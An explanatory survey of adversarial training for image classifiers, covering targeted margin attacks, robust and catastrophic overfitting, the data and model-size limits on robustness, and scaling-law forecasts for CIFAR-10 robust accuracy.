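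With two classes, the sum has only one term, so maximizing cross-entropy is the same as maximizing the margin. With more classes, the attacker can raise the sum by bringing many wrong classes close to the correct one without any of them overtaking it.

Robey and colleagues give a linear example in which an attack that exactly maximizes the cross-entropy misses an error within its reach. The three classes have scores $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$, and the first class is correct. The original input $(0, -1)$ has scores $(1, 0, 0)$, and the attacker can move it a distance of up to 0.8. Adding $(0, 0.8)$ maximizes the cross-entropy, but the scores become $(0.2, 0, 0)$ and the classifier is still right. Adding about $(0.57, 0.57)$ instead changes the scores to about $(0.43, -0.57, 0.57)$, so the classifier wrongly chooses the third class.

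### Different objectives for attacker and trainer

The attacker can avoid this problem without going back to counting errors. Ignoring exact ties, a perturbation causes an error exactly when some wrong class has a positive margin. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when

$$\max_{j \ne y} \; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; m_j(\delta) > 0.$$

For each wrong class, the attacker can look for the perturbation that gives it the largest margin, and then choose the best of these. Robey and colleagues combine this attack with a trainer who still minimizes cross-entropy:

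$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\right], \quad \text{where } \delta^* \text{ maximizes } \max_{j \ne y} m_j(\delta).$$

The players now have different objectives, so one's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss. Game theorists call this a non-zero-sum game. The attack is called BETA, short for "best targeted attack", and training with it works as follows:

1. For each wrong class, start from a random allowed perturbation.
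2. Repeatedly move each perturbation along the gradient of its own class's margin, and project it back into $\mathcal{S}$.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin.
4. Hold it fixed and take a gradient step on $\theta$ to lower the cross-entropy.

Using a surrogate for both players can still give a robustness guarantee, although Robey and colleagues write that it voids all of them. For every perturbation, the error count is at most the cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$, so if a trainer could prove that the *maximum* cross-entropy was below $\ln 2$, no allowed perturbation would cause an error. Maximizing cross-entropy instead of the error count makes this bound looser than it needs to be, and it means that an attack can miss errors that exist. The bound from BETA is tighter, because the cross-entropy at $\delta^*$ can't exceed the maximum, but it also holds only if the attacker solves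 the maximization exactly.

In tests on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, BETA's estimates of robust accuracy differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, and BETA ran about five times faster. However, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack also targets each wrong class separately, so evaluators using AutoAttack were already avoiding the mismatch. When Robey and colleagues ran that attack for the same 30 steps as BETA, it did at least as well on all nine models.

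Training with BETA made less difference. Robey and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-18, and kept the version that performed best on separate validation images. The last two columns show its accuracy under PGD and under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Training attack | Attack gradients per image | Unaltered images | 40-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
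| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 83.7% | 45.9% | 44.4% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 90 | 85.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 180 | 82.1% | 49.2% | 45.3% |

With ten steps each, the two methods produce almost equally robust networks, though BETA needs nine times as many gradients because there are nine wrong classes. Doubling BETA's steps raises accuracy against APGD by only one point. BETA's advantage is clearer when networks are trained to the end, because it avoids robust overfitting.

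The mismatch may do little harm here because, on many images, the model is likely to confuse the correct class with only one or two others. One term then dominates the sum in the cross-entropy formula, and both attacks move in nearly the same direction. The effect could be larger with more classes, but so would the amount of computation, since ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes would require 999 perturbations per image.

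### Best responses that never settle

The trainer could also retrain fully on each new set of adversarial examples instead of taking one gradient step. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this may never converge, even for a linear classifier. Their data has some features that an attacker can only weaken and others that the attacker can reverse.

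Suppose two features have independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Their averages are 1 and 0.1 for label $+1$, and −1 and −0.1 for label $-1$. The attacker can shift each feature by 0.3. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to the averages for label $+1$. The attacker responds by shifting each feature against its weight, and the trainer retrains on the shifted data.

| Round | Averages for label $+1$ in the training data | New weights | Accuracy under the worst attack |
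|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) | 75% |
| 1 | (0.7, −0.2) | (0.7, −0.2) | 71% |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.4) | 69% |
| 3 | (0.7, −0.2) | (0.7, −0.2) | 71% |

The second weight changes sign in every round because the attacker always alters the second feature so that the current weight pushes the prediction toward the wrong class. Both classifiers in this cycle are less robust than the one trained on unaltered data.

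A stable solution exists. If the attacker shifts the second feature by only 0.1, its average becomes 0 for both labels, and the trainer's best weights are (0.7, 0). The attacker then gains nothing by shifting the second feature differently, so neither side has a reason to change. Accuracy under the worst attack is 76%, the highest any linear classifier can reach here. Balcan and colleagues prove that their game has exactly one such equilibrium and that it is robust, but alternating best responses don't reach it.

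Ordinary adversarial training is less extreme, because the attacker responds after every small step. The attack pushes the second weight down when it is positive and up when it is negative, so the weight stays near zero, and gets closer as the step size shrinks. This agrees with the earlier guarantee for linear classifiers, whose worst-case loss is convex. Balcan and colleagues also saw training fail to converge in experiments, so small steps may not always be enough in practice.

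### Why the method works as well as it does

Small steps also help with the two tied gradients. Suppose the trainer starts from the tie and at each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient of whichever input has the higher loss. The first step, against $g_1$, raises the worst-case loss from 1 to 1.1. Input 2 now has the higher loss, so the second step is against $g_2$. This step brings the worst-case loss back to 1 and leaves the loss on input 2 at 0.975. After 17 steps, both losses are 0.9, even though seven of those steps raised the worst-case loss.

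Nine of the 17 steps were against $g_1$ and eight were against $g_2$. These are the proportions that produced the shortest vector, so the trainer moved overall in the direction DDi would have chosen, while using only one attack at a time. This is why the convergence theorem of Davis and Drusvyatskiy doesn't require every step to lower the worst-case loss, as long as the sequence makes progress.

The zigzagging does slow training, because the trainer could have covered the same distance in a single step with the shortest vector. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that parameter gradients are larger and vary more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, which slows the standard optimizer. Conflicting worst inputs may be part of the reason, although gradients also vary from one image to another.

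The argument assumes that the attack finds the worst input each time, but PGD on a deep network finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues respond that we can restrict the attacker to a smaller region in which this local maximum is the global one. The gradient step then lowers the loss on a true adversarial example. However, this guarantees progress only on the example found, just as each repair in the table of settings A, B and C fixed only the reported failure. The clustered losses are more reassuring, because if nearly every local maximum is about equally bad, it matters less which one PGD finds. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, though, that isolated, much higher maxima could exist.

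Their main evidence is still the steady fall in the loss under attack during training. But that loss can also fall because the attack becomes less effective, as happened with FGSM. Tests with stronger attacks confirm that much of the improvement from PGD training is real, but nobody can compute the exact worst-case loss of a large network after each step to see how often it rises.

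## Why can more adversarial training make a model less robust?

Adversarial training can keep lowering the loss under attack on the training images while the model gets worse at resisting the same attack on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this happens routinely and named it robust overfitting. In a separate failure, called catastrophic overfitting, a model trained with one-step attacks loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks within about one epoch (one pass through the training data).

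### The discovery

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, training a wide network for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD. They started the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, at 0.1 and divided it by ten after 100 epochs and again after 150. Throughout, they tracked robust error, the share of images the network gets wrong under attack.

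Robust error on test images reached its lowest point, 43.2%, soon after the first cut in the learning rate. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, even though robust error on the training images kept falling. Error on unaltered test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so ordinary accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

The same thing happened on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet:

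| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figures are the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training an existing model instead of training one from scratch, and its final error had a standard deviation of almost nine points.

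In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling, or at least levels off, even after a network fits its training set perfectly. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) compares ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. After 200 epochs of adversarial training, a network had a robust accuracy of 84% on training images and 43% on test images, a gap of 41 points. The corresponding gap for ordinary training was always below ten points. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust both at their best epoch and at the end of training, but still lost robustness between the two.

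### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the parameters from the best epoch. Rice and colleagues chose that epoch without using the test set, by measuring robust error on 1,000 training images they had set aside. The robust test error for a smaller network, ResNet-18, was 46.9% with this method and 46.7% when they chose the epoch using the test images.

This result undercut the claims for newer algorithms. TRADES, then a leading method, trains a network to classify unaltered images correctly and to change its predictions as little as possible under attack. Its creators reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, well below the usual figure for PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on stopping soon after the first learning-rate cut, and that the error rose to 50.6% when they ran TRADES to the end. Plain PGD training, with the same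 architecture and test attack, reached 42.3% at its best epoch. They concluded that PGD training with early stopping matches virtually all the gains then claimed for newer methods, though TRADES was the only method claiming better robustness that they reran.

They also tried standard remedies for overfitting on ResNet-18, with the best setting they could find for each:

| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
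|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Blanking out a patch of each image | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Blending pairs of images and their labels | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images, labelled by another model | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping alone, and only when the two were combined. With the extra images but no early stopping, robust error no longer rose steadily, but it varied so much from epoch to epoch that its final average was no better than with early stopping alone.

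### Hard examples and wrong labels

Late in training, the network may be memorizing images that it has no general way to classify robustly. Lee and Chung (2026) looked for such images in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and examined each network at its best epoch. All 60 ResNet-18 networks failed on the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

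Lee and Chung then replaced up to 20% of the training images that every network got right with images that every network got wrong. The more they replaced, the more test robustness declined during training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they manipulated the suspected cause.

They also varied the labels through distillation, in which a student network learns to match the probabilities given by a robust teacher network. One teacher spread its probability over several classes on the hard images. Across five distillation methods, its students lost an average of 0.53 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training. Another teacher made confident predictions on those images, and its students lost 7.23 points. The two teachers also differed in other ways, but across a wider collection, teachers that were more uncertain on the hard images tended to have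 more robust students. Matching an uncertain teacher's probabilities pushes a student less toward memorizing a definite answer.

Wrong labels may explain some of the hard images, but probably not most. A much larger network got only 1,559 images wrong in all 60 runs. So for at least 3,658 of ResNet-18's 5,217 hard images, at least one run of the larger network matched the given label. This suggests that ResNet-18 lacked capacity, although a larger network can also memorize wrong labels more easily.

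More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove that fitting noisy labels forces a gap between training and test loss. They use squared loss and assume that moving an input changes the model's output by at most $k$ times the distance moved. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise, $R$ the training loss on unaltered inputs and $\varepsilon$ the distance an attacker can move an input. Then

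$$\text{robust test loss} - \text{robust training loss} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{R} + k\varepsilon\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, $R = 0.01$ and $k\varepsilon = 0.05$, the gap is at least 0.0175. But the bound is largest at $\varepsilon = 0$, where there is no attack, so it can't explain why adversarial training suffers more than ordinary training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection to earlier explanations based on memorizing random labels in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*. A gap can also widen without the test loss getting worse.

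### Sharp loss landscapes

A loss landscape is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* measures this by moving the weights in random directions and attacking the images again at each new position. The landscape stayed flat until the best epoch, the 103rd, then became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. Earlier studies missed this pattern, having reused adversarial examples made for the original weights, which underestimated the loss.

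Sharpness is hard to measure because multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by ten and dividing the next by ten can change the measured sharpness without changing the network's outputs. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) designed measures that such rescaling doesn't affect, and also found that flatness declines during robust overfitting.

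Adversarial weight perturbation adds an attack on the weights to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \rho(\theta + v).$$

Here $\rho$ is the average worst-case loss, as before, and $\mathcal{V}$ limits the change in each layer to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights. For each batch, the trainer attacks the images, shifts the weights to raise the batch's loss, and computes the gradient at the shifted weights. It then undoes the shift and applies the gradient step to the original weights. Adding this procedure to several existing training methods made the resulting models more robust.

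Flatness alone isn't enough, however. Of the methods compared, early stopping gave the flattest landscape but not the best test robustness, because it ended training when robust accuracy was only about 60% even on the training images. Sharpness may also be a symptom of memorization. Penalizing sharpness probably makes individual images harder to memorize, so the fact that it improves robustness doesn't show which one causes the other.

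### A trainer too strong for the attacker

Wang and colleagues trace robust overfitting to the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, it didn't occur when they kept the rate constant, but it began immediately whenever they cut the rate, and larger cuts made it worse. Overfitting seems to depend on the rate being low. Rice and colleagues saw it on SVHN before any cut, but they had started that training at a rate of 0.01, which their CIFAR-10 training reached only after its first cut.

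Wang and colleagues argue that small updates let the trainer fit intricate boundaries around individual training images faster than the attacker can find new weaknesses. To check this, they tested adversarial examples that fooled a network at epoch 60 on the same network from epoch 150 onwards. The later network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly if the learning rate had stayed constant, but most of them if it had been cut.

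They also explain why this memorization makes a network easier to fool. Suppose an attack adds faint patterns typical of cats to a training picture of a dog. A network that memorizes the result as "dog" learns to associate those cat patterns with dogs. An attacker can then make it mistake a new picture of a cat for a dog by strengthening patterns that cats already have, which are easy to find.

This explanation predicts that if attacks during training often made the model classify dogs as cats, then after the learning-rate cut, attacks on test images should more often make it classify cats as dogs. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes. The correlation grew after the cut and stayed close to zero when the learning rate was not cut.

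Robust overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack. In one study, it got worse as the attack budget rose from zero to about 10/255, then eased at larger budgets. This is what one would expect if a strong enough attacker can keep up with the trainer. The study's remedies therefore either strengthen the attack or restrain the trainer, for example with a smaller cut in the learning rate. A combined method showed little or no robust overfitting even after 500 epochs.

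This account fits well with Lee and Chung's. Hard images give the model something to memorize, and a low learning rate lets it do so.

### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) suggests that late in adversarial training, models discard features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help distinguish a car from an animal, but they also raise the score for "truck". If the label puts all probability on "car", training can reduce the loss further by giving wheels less weight.

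To measure this, they calculated how much each feature contributed to each class's score under attack, then summed the similarities between classes. This total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best epoch, then fell to 9.0 at the last. Robust accuracy rose from 36.9% to 47.8%, then fell to 42.5%. With distillation, the total barely changed between the best epoch and the last, which may be because a teacher can assign some probability to "truck" for a picture of a car.

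Most of this evidence is correlational. The total also fell to 2.1 during catastrophic overfitting, so the model could be losing shared features because it is losing robustness. Wei and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model with three classes, training against a large enough budget gives shared features no weight, even though using them would improve robust accuracy. But their proof averages over the whole data distribution rather than a finite training set, so it describes a conflict between loss and accuracy that would exist even with unlimited data. It doesn't explain why robustness improves on training images while it declines on new ones.

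### Is the wrong surrogate to blame?

Robey and colleagues blame the use of cross-entropy for the attack. Their training curves compare PGD with BETA, which maximizes the margin of each wrong class instead. With PGD training, robust test accuracy jumps after the learning-rate cut at epoch 100 and then falls. With BETA, the later fall disappears. Their results for the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-10 are:

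| Training attack | 40-step PGD, best → last | APGD, best → last |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.9% → 39.5% | 44.4% → 42.6% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 43.9% → 42.6% | 41.4% → 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.2% → 45.0% | 44.3% → 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.2% → 48.7% | 45.3% → 45.3% |

APGD is an unreliable measure of the decline from PGD training, which it makes look small. It is supposed to be the stronger attack, but the final PGD-trained network had 42.6% accuracy against APGD and only 39.5% against plain PGD. The true robust accuracy can't be higher than 39.5%.

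BETA prevents most of the decline, but these curves don't establish that the surrogate is the reason, because BETA also uses nine times as many gradients per step as PGD. Wang and colleagues would expect a stronger attack to reduce robust overfitting whatever loss it maximized. A fairer test would give PGD the same number of gradients, spread over nine starting points, but Robey and colleagues didn't report one.

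Their explanation also doesn't easily account for the timing. The attacker maximizes the wrong quantity from the first epoch, but the decline begins only after the learning rate is cut, and Wang and colleagues avoided it by not cutting the rate. A poorly chosen attack should also miss errors on both training and test images, so it doesn't by itself explain why the same attack succeeds less often on training images and more often on test images.

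### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step attacks such as FGSM use only the slope of the loss at their starting point, so they can step past the worst inputs. Suppose the budget is 8 and the loss after a shift of $s$ is $s(8-s)/16$, which rises to 1 at $s = 4$ and falls back to 0 at $s = 8$. FGSM jumps straight to 8 and misses the peak. PGD with steps of 2 reaches the peak on its second step. Training on FGSM examples can therefore reach a low loss by curving the loss surface this way, without making the model robust.

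*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) surveys the many attempts to prevent this. Some start the attack from a random point, add more noise or adjust the step size. Others add a penalty that keeps gradients at neighbouring inputs aligned, so a single step is less misleading.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 100 batches during plain FGSM training to examine the collapse more closely. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to zero. FGSM had stopped working as an attack, so the network was in effect training on unaltered images.

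Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed 44–46% accurate under PGD throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Because the loss is nearly flat along this path, the gradient does little to move the weights back. Pan concludes that the random noise of training makes the weights drift along the path.

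This suggests a simple guard. After each epoch, the trainer measures accuracy under PGD on 1,000 validation images. If it is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the trainer resets the weights to their running average. Pan added this guard to a one-step method that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on unaltered and attacked images. Without the guard, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. With it, none did. Accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows, with Tiny-ImageNet being a reduced version of ImageNet:

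| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step method with guard | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Best earlier one-step method | 50.10% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Plain PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |

Of the unguarded runs on CIFAR-10, the two that didn't collapse averaged 50.67%, and the two that did scored about 7.5%. So the guard prevents collapses, but it doesn't make a run more robust if that run wouldn't have collapsed anyway. The whole method takes about half as long as PGD training.

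None of the four runs with the guard collapsed, but this is weak evidence that the guard prevents collapses. It intervened in only one run on CIFAR-10 and never on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. The other random seed that had collapsed without the guard did not collapse with it, even though the guard made no resets. Pan notes that even adding extra measurements can change which runs collapse, so that difference was probably luck. Zero collapses in four runs is also statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

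The guard does seem to have saved that one run. Resetting the run at a fixed epoch also saved it, and with a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the reset came an epoch too late and the run ended at 7.94%. But the guard can't save plain FGSM training, where Pan mainly measured the drift, because the running average eventually drifts there too.

### Optimization or generalization?

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of optimization. The attack no longer comes close to finding the worst-case perturbation, so training lowers a loss that is a poor measure of the worst-case loss. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the training images is enough to reveal this failure. The mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error is also an optimization problem, because it affects which perturbations the attack finds on any image.

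Robust overfitting is a failure of generalization. The network does get better at resisting the attack on its training images, so testing on those images can't reveal the problem. Preventing sudden collapse doesn't prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM, reducing its step size from 10/255 to 7/255 avoided the collapse, but robust test error under PGD still rose gradually from 53.7% to 59.8%.

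If robust overfitting comes from memorizing a finite training set, enough new images should remove it. Training for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 shows the network each of the 50,000 training images 200 times, or 10 million images counting repeats. With 100 million generated images, the same amount of training would not need to repeat any.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that images from diffusion models, a type of image generator, consistently improve robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet when the classifier also learns to match the generator's internal representations. But higher robustness doesn't show that robustness has stopped declining late in training, because choosing the best epoch can hide the decline. The benefit also doesn't automatically pass from one network to another. Lee and Chung's confident teacher was trained on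 100 million generated images, yet its students still lost about seven points by the end of training on CIFAR-10. Large synthetic datasets probably reduce robust overfitting, but the 2026 results don't show that they eliminate it.

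## How much do data, model size and computation help?

More training images make image classifiers more robust. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 percentage points since the model of Mądry and colleagues, and much of the gain came with hundreds of millions of generated images. But in theory, robust learning can require vastly more data and larger networks than ordinary learning. Trends fitted to CIFAR-10 results also suggest that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

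### Why one example can be enough for accuracy but not robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a very simple task. Each of two classes is a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, and an input with label $y = \pm 1$ is

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g.$$

The unknown vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise $g$ is Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate. The learner averages $y_i x_i over $n$ examples to get weights $w$, then predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$.

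With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 5$, each weight learned from a single example is mostly noise, but the errors largely cancel in $w \cdot x$. The margin on new inputs averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is wrong about 0.006% of the time.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.25 can lower the margin by $0.25 \sum_i |w_i|$, as with any linear classifier. The errors don't cancel in this sum because every term is positive.

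| Training examples | Margin lost to the attack | Average margin left | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,200 | −200 | 53% |
| 2 | 7,300 | 2,700 | 8% |
| 4 | 5,400 | 4,600 | 0.04% |

Four examples are plenty here, but the number needed grows with the dimension $d$. If the noise $\sigma$ grows like $d^{1/4}$, which is about the most that still allows learning from one example, the learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples to be robust. A task with 100 times as many dimensions needs about ten times as many examples.

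Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learner can do much better, even with unlimited computing power. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, the robust error of any algorithm is close to one half. In the proof, the attacker takes the best estimate $z$ of $\theta^*$ from the examples, subtracts it from every input labelled $+1$, and adds it to every input labelled $-1$. Given what the learner knows, the two classes then look identical, so it can only guess. The budget allows this attack when no entry of $z$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, which is likely when there are too few examples to move the estimate far from zero. Because of the constants in the bound, however, it rules out learning from a single training example only once $d$ reaches about three million, given the noise level and budget of the worked example.

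The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. A learner can round each coordinate to the nearer value, which undoes any change smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robustness too. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and when Schmidt and colleagues built similar rounding into a network, the network needed far fewer training digits to become robust. The rounding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

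### Tasks that need exponentially more data

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a task where the gap between ordinary and robust learning is exponential. All but one of the $d$ coordinates are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number $\delta$. An ordinary classifier can read the last coordinate and never make a mistake. An attacker who can move an input by $\delta$ can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule.

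For 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, the proof uses 23 dimensions. The rule then covers $2^{22}$ combinations, or about 4.2 million, and the examples reveal at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, any learner is right half the time on average, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. Bubeck and colleagues used a similar revealing coordinate in tasks where the obstacle was computation, but no amount of computation would help here.

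Exponentially many training examples are also enough for robust classification, provided that some robust classifier exists. Say inputs have $d$ coordinates between 0 and 1, and this classifier tolerates changes of up to $\delta$ to every coordinate. With $37\lceil 1/\delta \rceil^d$ training examples, copying the label of the nearest one is then 99% accurate under changes of up to $\delta/2$. For CIFAR-10 images and changes of up to 8/255, the formula gives about $10^{3700}$ training examples.

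Real images may not behave like an arbitrary rule, so Prach and Lampert looked for the same pattern in CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each, and trained ordinary networks on different subsets of these directions.

| Directions kept | Share of the variation | Ordinary test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
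| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

A classifier can be fairly accurate using only faint patterns, which small perturbations can erase, but not using only the strongest ones. With only the first 16 directions and everything after the first 512 kept, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, while a robust one reached 35%.

They also trained robust networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, holding total computation fixed. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about five points. Extra computation without extra data helped much less. These networks limit how fast their outputs can change with the input, which makes certificates easy to compute. The attacker could move an image only a total distance of 36/255, so the five-point figure doesn't apply to the usual test, where every colour value can move by up to 8/255.

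### How large a network has to be

A robust classifier can also be too complicated for a network of reasonable size. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, place points on a grid and give them arbitrary labels, which a slight shift in one last coordinate again reveals. A linear classifier can separate the classes. A robust network has to store the labels of most of the grid, and a network's parameters limit how many labellings it can represent. If the grid points are $2\varepsilon$ apart, keeping the robust test error below a certain constant takes on the order of

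$$(2\varepsilon)^{-(d-1)/6}$$

parameters. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 61 dimensions, that is $10^{10}$, up to a constant factor.

Fitting a training set robustly takes far fewer parameters. Li and colleagues prove that about $Nd$ parameters are enough for $N$ well-separated examples in $d$ dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, $Nd$ is about 154 million, which is within the range of existing networks. The same product appears in the "law of robustness", which More and colleagues summarize. Under certain assumptions about the data, a model needs at least on the order of $Nd$ parameters to fit its training examples *smoothly*, far more than it needs merely to fit them.

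If the data lie on a surface with $k$ dimensions, the required size is exponential in $k$ instead of $d$. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that $k$ is roughly ten for MNIST. But the lower bound is still for the hardest possible labelling, and the labels of photographs are far from arbitrary. These theorems show that a task can be easy to learn and have a robust classifier, yet be infeasible to learn robustly. Experiments are needed to determine whether CIFAR-10 is such a task.

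### When adversarial training makes things worse

With very little data, adversarial training can leave a model less robust than ordinary training would. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for linear classifiers when the attack acts directly on the feature that determines the class.

Suppose the first coordinate is $+6$ or $-6$, depending on the label, and the other 999 are noise of variance 1. With 50 training examples, the noise alone separates the classes, typically by a margin of about 4.5. Ordinary training run to convergence weights the signal and the noise in the ratio 6 to 4.5. An attacker with a budget of 4.5 shrinks the signal to 1.5. Adversarial training uses only this weakened signal, so it weights signal and noise in the ratio 1.5 to 4.5. The resulting classifier relies mainly on noise, which doesn't help classify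 new inputs. Under the same attack at test time, the ordinary classifier is wrong about 2% of the time and the adversarially trained one about 31%.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in photographs of birds, where the attacker lightened or darkened the bird. Adversarial training hurt with fewer than about 200 training images and helped with more. It also hurt on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker could black out a 2×2 square, and a more thorough attack during training made the result worse. These attacks are visible and remove information about the object, so the results don't show that training against the usual small changes to every pixel hurts in the same way.

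### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defenses mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255, the model of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. In an April 2026 copy of the table, the leader was still a 2024 model, which was trained with 300 million synthetic images and scores 73.71%. Another 2024 entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a different attack. According to *VanillaBench*, the newest model on the leaderboard in July 2026 still dated from 2024. One of its figure captions gives a range of 27–64% for robust accuracy on this test, but both of these 2024 models score above that range.

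Larger networks account for only part of the progress. The leaderboard has several entries for one large architecture, WideResNet-70-16:

| Extra training images | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 57.14% |
| Images from outside CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 66.10% |
| 50 million images from better generators | 2023 | 70.69% |

The training methods also differ, so the images may not explain the whole gain. But the last two rows suggest that the quality of generated images matters as well as their number.

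### A scaling law for robustness

The leading model of 2024 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They studied how much robustness could improve with more data and larger models. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and showed each network almost every image only once. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. Training used ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss, so each training step took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

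They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and would be 0 for a perfect match. Their best generator had an FID of 1.65. For perfect data, their main formula predicts a test loss of

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. Ten times as many parameters shrink the first term by 42%, and ten times as much data shrinks the second by 41%. Nothing shrinks the 0.48. A second fitted line, accuracy $= 1.2575 - 0.7496L$, converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack.

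| Parameters and images (each) | Training operations | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ | $8 \times 10^{19}$ | 73% |
| $10^{10}$ | $8 \times 10^{23}$ | 84% |
| $10^{12}$ | $8 \times 10^{27}$ | 88% |
| $10^{13}$ | $8 \times 10^{29}$ | 89% |
| No limit | No limit | 90% |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Their record model used a little over $10^{21}$. With images of the quality they had, their formula puts the limit at about 84%, below human performance.

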